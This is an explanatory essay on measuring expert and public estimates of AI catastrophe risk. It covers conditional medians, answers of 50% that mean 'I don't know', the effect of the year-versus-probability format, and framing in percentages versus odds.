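| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid. Speed may not account for the whole difference, because experts may imagine that a world with rapid progress also has weaker laws or fiercer competition. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. A vaguer question might never have revealed this disagreement about what would happen.

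Experts' answers depend heavily on how large a disaster the question specifies. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, and the median expert put the probability at 62%. If LEAP had asked only whether AI would cause a "catastrophe" by 2050, answers could have ranged from about 1% to 62%, depending on the size of disaster each expert pictured.

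The clairvoyant could settle most of LEAP's definition by counting deaths, but deciding which deaths AI directly caused would take more judgement. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who attributed more to it argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers that don't involve AI were substantial. The two groups may differ partly because they disagree about what counts as a cause.

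Careful definitions can also produce results that seem wrong. LEAP asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a restriction, but it didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. At least the institute could tell this immediately from the definition.

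### Why the two medians don't make one forecast

It is tempting to average LEAP's 2% and 10% and report that experts put the risk at 6%. But each number is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of a catastrophe if a particular scenario comes true. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall probability would be:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid)

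Someone who accepts the 2% and the 10%, and thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, should put the overall risk at 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. With an 80% chance of rapid progress, it would be 8.4%. The simple average is right only if the two scenarios are equally likely. Progress could also fall between them, and that scenario would need its own probability and risk estimate.

Knowing how likely the experts think each scenario is would still not be enough, because medians don't combine the way one person's probabilities do. Take three imaginary experts:

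| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2% | 10% | 90% | 9.2% |
| Second expert | 1% | 30% | 50% | 15.5% |
| Third expert | 4% | 5% | 20% | 4.2% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 50% | 9.2% |

If we put the medians of the first three columns into the formula, we get 6%, but the median of the experts' own overall risks is 9.2%. The median in each column can come from a different person, so the formula can mix one expert's view of slow progress with another's view of how likely it is. To get the right answer, we have to combine each expert's numbers before taking the median.

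The 2023 survey's 5% lies between LEAP's 2% and 10%, but the two surveys asked different questions, so these numbers don't show whether their respondents agree. LEAP's event includes a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves everyone else to rebuild, which few people would call extinction. It excludes a takeover in which nobody dies, which the 2023 survey may well include. The 5% also has no deadline and doesn't assume any particular speed of progress.

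### Objections to asking at all

Some researchers object to the premise of the 2023 survey as well as its wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many questions are written from the perspective of people who already expect doom. Some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

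A conditional question is fine as long as people report the condition along with the answer, and LEAP's questions are conditional too. In the 2023 survey, the objection applies to the question with five outcomes, which included the assumption that such machines will exist. None of the three extinction questions included that assumption, and their medians were 5% or 10%, so it can't have produced the headline figure.

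Dietterich complains more broadly that the survey focuses on how much to worry, when a careful analysis of each risk is needed. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, partly because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Specifying a cause might not have made the answers less alarming, though. Of the three versions of the question, the only one that named a cause, human inability to control AI, got the highest answers.

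Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously. In its FAQ, AI Impacts adds that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried, and that policy rests on guesses anyway. It also says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, so its position is closer to Dietterich's than the argument suggests. The reply is a good defence of asking. More than half of the respondents gave extinction or something like it a probability of at least 5%, which refutes the claim that nobody in the field is worried but is much weaker evidence that the true probability is near 5%.

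Critics have also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funders support effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI. AI Impacts says that it has little reason to please anyone because it can easily find money for this work, and that much of the money goes to respondents. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Her point about whose opinions the survey represents is fair, but nobody knows how much the medians would change if those researchers took part.

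### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", without suggesting any particular danger. The researchers answered in their own words, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into topics. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and existential risk in 3.4%. Karanam concludes that researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios.

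The UCL question ranks people's worries and doesn't measure a probability for any of them, so its result is compatible with the 2023 survey's. Someone who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a 5% chance may well name misinformation as their main worry and still answer 5% when asked about extinction. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought AI-spread misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any of the other ten scenarios listed.

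Even the ranking depends on how the team divided up the topics. Worries about aligning or controlling AI (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were all counted separately from existential risk (3.4%). Together, the five categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could fall under several topics. That is more than malicious use alone, but nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Researchers did name these problems more often than the catastrophic risks, though the gap is smaller than the 3.4% figure implies.

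AI Impacts replies that its own sample is more trustworthy. It compares its 15% response rate with 4% for a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which appears from its size to be the UCL survey, and says that they reported no effort to measure who didn't respond. This makes the UCL percentages less certain, but even with a better sample they would not be estimates of extinction risk.

Other surveys have asked for judgements that depend on a probability but don't reveal it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues, in which 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some people would call a 1% chance plausible and others wouldn't. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security leaders by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% put the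 probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Someone with a 1% threshold and a 2% estimate therefore counts the same as someone with a 30% threshold and a 50% estimate.

Answers to policy questions are even harder to turn into probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but the comparison can't show that it did. A person might want AI companies to slow down because of job losses or misinformation and still put the probability of extinction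 at zero.

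## When does an answer of 50% mean "I do not know"?

A person can understand a question about AI catastrophe and still have no idea of the answer. Most surveys ask for a number anyway, and many people in this position answer 50%. An analyst who treats that 50% as a probability estimate then records a very high estimate of the risk from someone who had none.

### Too many 50s

By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. Unusually many people answered exactly 50, though one would expect the answers to cluster at low numbers and become rarer towards 100. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, who later helped to run the 2005 flu survey, suspected that some of these people had the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind, which people use when they have no idea as well as when they think two outcomes are equally likely.

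Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, reported two studies of how the answer format affected the bump at 50%. The bump appeared when respondents had to come up with a number themselves, but vanished when they chose from a printed scale. If everyone who wrote 50 had believed 50%, they should have chosen it on the scale too.

*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) compared three ways of asking a nationally representative sample in the Netherlands about their chances of dying, catching flu and having other health problems. The study randomly gave each person an open question, a line running from 0% to 100%, or the same line with a magnifier that appeared when they clicked on it. Both lines produced fewer 50s than the open question, especially among people who were less good with numbers. Answers in all three formats were related to people's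 actual health and behaviour, and where the formats differed, the lines seemed to do slightly better.

The lines also reduced answers of 0% and 100%, so a printed scale could change more than the false 50s on a question about extinction. Replacing those 50s with lower numbers would reduce the average, but some people who would have written 0 might mark a point slightly above it, which would raise the average.

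### Asking people whether they knew

A more direct approach is to ask people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, then asked whether that number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People were more likely to choose "don't know" after answering 50% than after other answers. Those with less education or weaker number skills were more likely to answer 50%, and their greater tendency to say they didn't know accounted for the link.

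People's estimates of their probability of dying were also less informative when they said they didn't know. Old or ill people should generally give higher probabilities than young, healthy people, but the answers of those who said they didn't know were less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists.

Older Americans in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey, contradicted themselves more openly. Comerford (2021), in *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism*, describes an analysis by Hurd of people who had just put their chance of living to 75 at 50%. Asked straight afterwards whether they were as likely as not to reach 75, 63% said no. Contradictions were even more common when people were asked whether the stock market would rise.

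AI researchers are much better with numbers than the average member of the public, so they are probably less likely to answer 50% when they mean "I do not know." Their skill may help them avoid confusing the phrase "fifty-fifty" with a probability of 50%, but it doesn't tell them how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### A check that needs no confession

Stock-market surveys offer a way to find uninformative answers without relying on people to admit ignorance. From 1999 to 2001, interviewers for the Survey of Economic Expectations asked Americans to imagine investing $1,000 in a mutual fund. Respondents gave the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth a year later, and the interviewers used those answers to choose four amounts. Respondents then gave the percentage chance that the investment would be worth more than each one.

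Suppose someone says an investment might be worth anywhere from $600 to $1,100, and is then asked for the chance that it will be worth more than $500. They should say something close to 100%, because they just gave $600 as the lowest value. If they say 50%, they can't be using the same beliefs for both answers.

Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, applied this reasoning to the survey. The first amount was at or below the respondent's lowest value in about 70% of cases, so the check worked for most people. Gouret made few assumptions about what respondents meant by "lowest" and "highest", and called an answer uninformative only if it was far from anything their limits would allow. Even so, at least 65% of the 50% answers were uninformative.

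That percentage applies to the public's views of share prices, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for AI researchers. Another of Gouret's results may matter more for AI surveys. Answers of 50 made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers, and most of the rest were round numbers such as 10, 20 or 85. An expert who writes 10% for extinction may therefore have no more idea than one who writes 50%, even though 10% looks like a considered estimate.

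### What empty 50s do to an average

Suppose 85 of 100 experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3%, and the other 15 say 50% because they have no view. The median is 3%, but the mean is (85 × 3% + 15 × 50%) / 100, or about 10%. A newspaper could report that experts on average see a 10% chance of catastrophe, although none of them gave that estimate.

The broadest extinction question in the 2023 survey of AI authors had a similar gap, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If a quarter of respondents had answered 50% because they had no view, and the rest had averaged 5%, the mean would be about 16%.

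Sincere high estimates would produce the same gap, so we can infer from it that some people gave high numbers, but not why. If one respondent in eight really believed the risk was 95% and the others averaged 5%, the mean would again be about 16%. Some experts do hold such views, as Yampolskiy's 99.99% shows. In the imaginary group, the median and mean would not change if the 15 people who said 50% had thought about it for years and meant it.

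The median is usually a better guide when some people write 50% to mean "don't know", but their answers can still shift it. In the 2023 survey, the version of the question about an inability to control AI had a median of 10%, but only 51% of answers were at least that high. If about 3% of the people who answered this version had meant "don't know" by 50%, leaving them out would take the median below 10%.

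### Moving the extra 50s

An analyst who can't go back to the respondents can correct the distribution of their answers. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, proposed two procedures for answers to open questions. Both begin by estimating how many people would have answered 50% if they had been given a numerical scale. The analyst treats any 50s beyond that number as excess and moves them elsewhere in the distribution. According to Comerford, they go where answers are unusually scarce compared with a smooth curve.

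Suppose that a printed scale would have produced only three 50s in the imaginary group of 100, so the excess is 12. If we move those 12 answers to 3%, where everyone else is, the mean falls from about 10% to 4.4% and the median stays at 3%. This is a simplification, because real answers would be spread over many values, and the 12 would be spread among them too.

This correction depends on several assumptions:

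- The estimate of how many 50s a scale would produce has to suit the people and the question at hand. An estimate based on the public's views of health risks may not suit AI researchers.
- The distribution of real beliefs has to be smooth. If experts belong to two camps, one near 1% and the other near 90%, the scarcity of answers between them is genuine, and an analyst who fills the gap will invent moderates.
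- The people who wrote the excess 50s need to have some underlying belief, and it has to resemble other people's.

The last of these is the hardest to accept for AI catastrophe. Someone asked about their chance of dying in the next ten years at least knows their age and health, so they may have a real belief even if they carelessly answer "fifty-fifty". An AI researcher who has never thought about extinction may have no such belief. If so, changing their answer to 3% would replace one number they don't believe with another.

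Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested the procedures on some of their own earlier data, then applied them to probabilities from experts on groundwater pollution and on cleaning it up with microbes. So they thought the problem could affect experts as well as the public. But the procedures correct the distribution for a whole group and can't identify which individual answers of 50% mean "I do not know".

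Deleting suspicious answers can be arbitrary. In research on people's chances of survival, Comerford found that one analyst had dropped answers of 0% and kept those of 100%, while two others had done the opposite. Deleting every answer of 50% from an AI survey would be just as arbitrary, since it would remove the answers of people who really think the risk is about even.

Some evidence also suggests that the correction sometimes matters little. *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions* models answers to six probability questions in the Health and Retirement Study, allowing for rounding, 50s that aren't real probabilities and skipped questions. These 50s mattered for some of the questions, but allowing for all three did not have a large effect on the estimated distribution of real beliefs.

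This is reassuring for questions like whether someone will live to 75, where many people's actual estimates are near 50% anyway. But it is less reassuring for extinction, because an uninformative answer of 50% is much further from an actual estimate of 1% than from one of 60%. Gouret also objects to models in which only answers of 50% can be uninformative, because they count uninformative answers at other round numbers as real beliefs.

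### Other ways a small probability grows

Even people who don't think in terms of "fifty-fifty" can give answers too close to 50%. One reason is that people tend to divide probability evenly among the listed options. An even split gives AI catastrophe 50% if the options are "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe", but 25% if they are "AI catastrophe", "nuclear catastrophe", "pandemic" and "none of these", even though nothing about AI has changed.

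The number of options can affect a person's answer even if they lean only slightly toward an even split. If someone believes the risk is 1% but gives a tenth of the weight to an even split, then with two options they report 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. With five options, an even split gives each option 20%, so they report 2.9%.

Random error also inflates small probabilities. Suppose the members of a group all believe the risk is 1%, but half would err five points too high and half five points too low. The first half say 6%. The others can't say −4%, so they say 0%, and the average is 3%. The same errors around a belief of 50% would give 55% and 45%, which still average 50%. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe this as an end-of-scale effect, citing work by Baron and colleagues. The same effect pulls estimates near 100% down.

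Baron and colleagues also suggested that forecasters avoid extreme numbers when they feel they lack information a better-informed person would have. An AI researcher whose own reasoning points to 1% might say 5% because colleagues who study the subject seem worried. That may be sensible for one person, but if everyone in a group does it, the average will be too close to 50%. This is why forecasting researchers sometimes move pooled forecasts away from 50%.

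Experts may also avoid very low probabilities because they don't want to look foolish. An expert who says 0.01% will look reckless if a catastrophe nearly happens, while 1% or 2% is easy to defend to most people. If 100 experts all believe 0.1% but none will say less than 1%, both the mean and the median will be at least ten times too high. Using the median limits the effect of a minority who say 50% because they don't know, but it doesn't correct the error when most experts round up.

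It is hard to know how much this caution affects AI experts. Some evidence suggests that willingness to use the ends of a scale is partly a habit. Comerford compared how people over 50 in 15 countries estimated their chance of living another 11 to 15 years. In Denmark, 24% of respondents answered 100%, compared with 8.2% in Belgium, even though life expectancy was about a year lower in Denmark. But these differences don't show that anyone feared embarrassment. Fear of embarrassment could also lower an expert's answer, if colleagues think talk of extinction is silly.

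Confusing instructions can also produce answers of 50%. In an experiment by Schlag and Tremewan, a complicated method of rewarding participants for their stated beliefs confused those with lower cognitive ability, who answered 50% by mistake. This did not happen with a method based on frequencies. Organisers who use rewards to get more honest probabilities therefore need to check that people understand how the rewards work.

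### An audience at Harvard

A survey from March 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret an answer near 50%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before and after the talk, Kestin and Soares (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) asked the audience about extinction or disempowerment. They used the wording of the broadest question from the 2023 survey, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability bands instead of writing a number.

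Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median before the talk was in the 40–60% band. Kestin and Soares had labelled this band "roughly a coin flip", and it was the middle option of the seven, so it would have been an easy choice for someone with no view. But people who choose to attend a talk with that title may well be sincerely worried, and the instruction to assume little outside interference could also have raised their answers.

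The label resembles the term "even chance", which NATO uses for probabilities of 40% to 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 people a forecast from an imaginary intelligence analyst and asked what probability the analyst had in mind. The excess of 50s was smaller when the forecast included a numerical range than when it used only words. That suggests the numbers printed on the Harvard bands may have helped. However, the participants were interpreting someone else's forecast rather than giving their own.

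A median in the 40–60% band doesn't even show that many people chose that band. Before the talk, 51 of the 89 people (57%) chose 40% or higher, and 38 chose less. The median person is the 45th from the bottom, so as few as seven people could have chosen the 40–60% band, with the other 44 choosing higher numbers.

After the talk, the median moved to the 60–80% band, so more than half the audience were now giving answers that nobody would use to mean "fifty-fifty". People's confidence in their answers also rose by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and those who had known little about the subject changed the most. Some of them may have started with no view and formed one, but they may equally have had a real view that the talk changed, or have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

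Kestin and Soares asked people how confident they were on a scale that began at "pure guess", which could have helped to separate these explanations. But they don't report how confident the people in the coin-flip band were. If most of them had called their answer a pure guess, the case for reading the band as "don't know" would be much stronger.

### A test for AI experts

A simple follow-up question could distinguish people who think the chances are even from people who have no idea. In the 2008 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, as Gouret describes, people who gave a 50% chance that shares would rise were asked what they meant. They could say that a rise and a fall were about equally likely, or that they were "unsure about the chances". Researchers could ask anyone who gives a 50% chance of AI catastrophe whether they think it is about as likely as not, or just don't know. It is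 unclear whether anyone has asked AI experts this. The Harvard survey's confidence question comes close, but only ten of the 89 respondents described their prior exposure to the subject as "expert level".

Organisers could also check what a 50% answer means without relying on the expert's own explanation, by asking for the probability of catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and of disasters of different sizes. An expert who sincerely thinks the risk is high will usually give different numbers. One who answers 50% every time probably has no view, although someone who expects any catastrophe to come before 2030 and kill everyone could honestly give the same answer to each question.

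Assigning experts at random to an open question or a printed scale would also help. If fewer experts answered 50% on the scale, that would suggest that some who give 50% to the open question mean only that they do not know, because sincere estimates of 50% should mostly be the same in either format. The follow-up question should also go to everyone, as in Bruine de Bruin and Carman's 2012 study, since an expert who writes 5% or 10% may be guessing too.

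## How much does the form of a question change the answer?

People can answer the same question differently depending on its form, even when the question is clear and they have a considered opinion. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to different forms of the question and comparing their answers.

The 2023 survey of AI authors varied the form of both its extinction question and its questions about when AI will reach various abilities. Those dates matter because the risk of catastrophe this century depends partly on how soon someone builds very capable AI.

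### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the people asked about high-level machine intelligence (machines that outdo human workers at every task) estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it being feasible (the fixed-probability format). The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-year format). Grace and colleagues report that the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probability format and 34 years away in the fixed-year format. The fixed-year format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

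The 17 and the 34 come from curves that the researchers fitted to people's answers. Suppose someone gives 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. These are three points on a curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. To fill in the rest, the researchers used gamma curves, a family in which one adjustable number sets the shape and another sets the timescale. For each person, they chose the two numbers that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

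For the person just described, the method works well. A gamma curve that passes exactly through 50% at 20 years can also reach 10% after 4.9 years and 90% after 53. But the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match every set of three answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at the worst fits and found that the curve tended to match two of the points and miss the third. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

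The gap between the formats is already there in the raw answers, though, so poor fits didn't create it. People asked for years gave medians of 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance, while people asked for probabilities gave medians of 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years. The fixed-year answers are twice as late at both levels, the same ratio as 34 to 17. Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's points, and they barely changed the overall forecasts.

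One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust it too little. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among those who saw the 65. In the AI survey, respondents could write "never", and some did, but someone who read "90%" may have assumed that near-certainty must arrive at some point and looked for a reasonable year.

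The two formats may also bring different thoughts to mind. Someone asked for a year may picture the machines existing and work out how long they would take to build, while someone asked for the chance within 20 years may think first about what could go wrong.

Simple misunderstanding probably contributed too. The researchers discarded inconsistent answers from about 200 people, whose probabilities fell as the deadlines got later. Some of these people seem to have thought they were dividing 100% among separate periods. Someone who expects a 20% chance in the first decade and a further 25% in the second should answer 45% at 20 years, but would write 25% if they made this mistake. Because 25% is higher than 20%, the answers would look consistent and stay in the data, and the fitted curve would come out too late. Nobody knows how many such answers remain.

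The habit of giving answers close to 50% can't be the main cause of the gap between the formats. The median answer for 20 years was 30% in the fixed-year format, while the other group's answers imply 50%. That habit would have made the gap smaller.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, provides some evidence about which format works better in general. In the study, 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a given day. In one format, people divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the other, they gave the values that they thought the result had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling at or below. The second format is equivalent to asking experts for years rather than probabilities.

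The correlation between how well people forecast in one survey and how well they forecast in a later one was 0.58 when they gave values, but only 0.26 when they gave probabilities. This is a good reason to ask for values when the aim is to find skilled forecasters, although the format confused some people, who gave values in the wrong order. It isn't much of a reason to believe 17 years over 34, because a format can separate strong forecasters from weak ones and still push everyone's answers in the same direction.

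### Every task or every occupation

Other respondents forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. With both formats combined, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, compared with 2047 for the question about every task.

That is a gap of 69 years between two events that look almost identical. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

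The size of the gap in years depends partly on the curves fitted to people's answers. In the fixed-year format, people gave the chance of full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. A gamma curve that fits these answers almost perfectly reaches 50% after about 158 years. A constant yearly chance that gives 10% at 50 years misses the other two answers by only about two percentage points, but it takes 329 years to reach 50%. With these answers, the 50% date depends mainly on which kind of curve the analyst chooses.

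Comparing answers about the same 20-year period is cleaner because it requires no curve. The median answer was 30% when the question asked about every task and 2% when it asked about every occupation. Both questions used the same period and answer format, so most of the difference must come from something else in the questions.

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they point out that the two questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", such as a world war. That assumption should make the forecast for tasks earlier, so some of the gap would reflect a real difference in what the questions asked.

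The assumption is unlikely to explain a large part of the gap. The forecast for occupations reaches 20% by 2051, when the forecast for tasks is above 50%. For the assumption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to see about a 60% chance of a disruption by then that was bad enough to prevent full automation (50% × 40% = 20%), which seems far too high.

The questions that came before may have mattered more. Before people in the occupations group gave a date for all jobs, they forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and said when that would happen. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common choice, with 91 answers. Someone who has just given a date for one of the hardest jobs to automate can't sensibly give an earlier date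 for all jobs, while someone asked about "every task" can answer without thinking of a hard case. If this is the explanation, the later date may be the more carefully considered one.

Respondents may also have understood "full automation of labor" as machines actually replacing workers. The question included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", but the phrase suggests a world without jobs, and even careful readers can take it that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If many respondents read the phrase like that, the question was unclear, and part of the gap exists because the answers concern two different events.

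The choice of question can change an estimate of catastrophic risk. An analyst might think there is a 10% risk of catastrophe once machines can do all human work, and multiply that by the chance of reaching that point by 2100. In the survey, that chance is nearly 80% based on the question about tasks and nearly 50% based on the one about occupations. The analyst would therefore estimate the risk this century at almost 8% or almost 5%, with the same 10% figure in both cases.

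Adamczewski found that people report the forecast for tasks far more widely than the later one for occupations, so most readers see only the earlier date. He recommends combining the two. By his method, the chance that machines can do all tasks or occupations is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The combined forecast is a fairer summary of what the respondents said, but it is more accurate only if the true date lies near the middle of the two forecasts, and nothing in the survey shows that it does.

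### Percentages or odds

The largest known framing effect on estimates of AI risk comes from a survey of the public. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

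The institute then questioned the same sample again in a different form. It showed people ten examples of probabilities written as odds, including a 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. People then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| | Median in percentages | Median as odds, after the examples | How many times lower |
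|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Nothing anyone knows about AI could justify a change this large. The median estimate was only five times as high in LEAP's rapid scenario as in its slow one, even though the two describe very different worlds.

The examples are an obvious possible cause. After reading about lightning and presidents, people may have started from those numbers and adjusted too little. They may also have taken the examples as hints, assuming that whoever wrote the survey chose numbers near the right answer. People had no reason to take the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel as a hint, since the wheel appeared to stop at random.

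The answer format itself could have a strong effect. Most percentages people see in daily life, such as election forecasts or the chance of rain, are whole numbers between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes naturally. If asked for odds, the same person may think of lotteries and write "1 in a million". The first answer is 10,000 times the second, even though both express the same vague feeling.

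The experiment can't separate these explanations because the format and the examples changed together. The question about odds also came later, so some people may have reconsidered, or guessed from being asked again that their first answers were too high. Randomly assigning people to four groups would resolve most of this uncertainty: percentages with examples, percentages without, odds with examples and odds without. If the examples lowered answers in both formats, anchoring would be the better explanation.

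The typical lifespan of a species suggests an extinction risk of one in 10,000 per century, before adding any risk from nuclear weapons or AI. The graduates' answer of 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower. That comparison has its own problems, but it is a reason to doubt the low answers as well as the high ones, and so to doubt that odds are the more accurate format.

Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed than the public. In comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about the tournament, one of its employees wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee's personal view was that it had affected the tournament's forecasters less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A critic agreed that the effect would be smaller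 but replied that these reasons don't show how much smaller. If the public's answers fell by a factor of 600,000, an effect a thousand times weaker would still cut an expert's 3% to 0.005%.

The tournament's results give some support to the employee's view. Superforecasters answered in percentages, and their median for AI causing extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the format didn't stop them from giving very small numbers. It could still have affected their estimates for 2100, where the median was 0.38%.

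A direct test would be better, but there doesn't seem to be a published one for either group. The institute listed finding better ways to ask about low probabilities as a next step, in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*. In October 2025, Grace and colleagues said only that a similar effect "might apply" to AI researchers. They mention one piece of evidence against it: respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher answers. That evidence is weak, because people who are already worried are more likely to think about the subject.

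Organisers could avoid the choice of format by asking experts for comparisons. An expert could say whether extinction from AI this century is more or less likely than drawing the ace of spades from a shuffled pack (1 in 52). An expert who says it is less likely would then compare it with less and less likely events until the answer changes. The expert would never have to produce a number. But the organisers would still have to choose the first event, and a different choice might lead to a different answer.

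### Describing a catastrophe by its parts

Describing the same event in more detail can also change an answer. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain why. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Listing an event's parts brings to mind more reasons it could happen, so it seems more likely.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. One group gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. Another group judged the parts separately, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. These add up to 73%, although the three categories together cover the same deaths the first group judged.

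In the theory's mathematics, each description has a level of support, which measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Listing the ways an event could happen can raise its support but not lower it. Suppose an expert's support is 1 for "an AI catastrophe this century" and 19 for "no AI catastrophe". They will give a probability of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Now suppose the question lists the routes to catastrophe: an AI system that escapes human control, a pandemic virus designed with AI, a nuclear war started by a false AI warning, or any other AI catastrophe. The expert may have half forgotten the virus and the false warning. If the reminder doubles the support for catastrophe to 2, the answer rises to 2/(2 + 19), or 9.5%, even though the expert has learned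 nothing new.

The same technique can also lower the estimate. If the question instead listed ways a catastrophe might fail to happen, such as slow technical progress, strict regulation, successful safety research and small accidents that prompt early action, the support for "no AI catastrophe" might double to 38. The expert would then say 1/39, or 2.6%. Someone who wants a higher or lower number can get it by choosing which outcome to describe in detail, without writing anything inaccurate.

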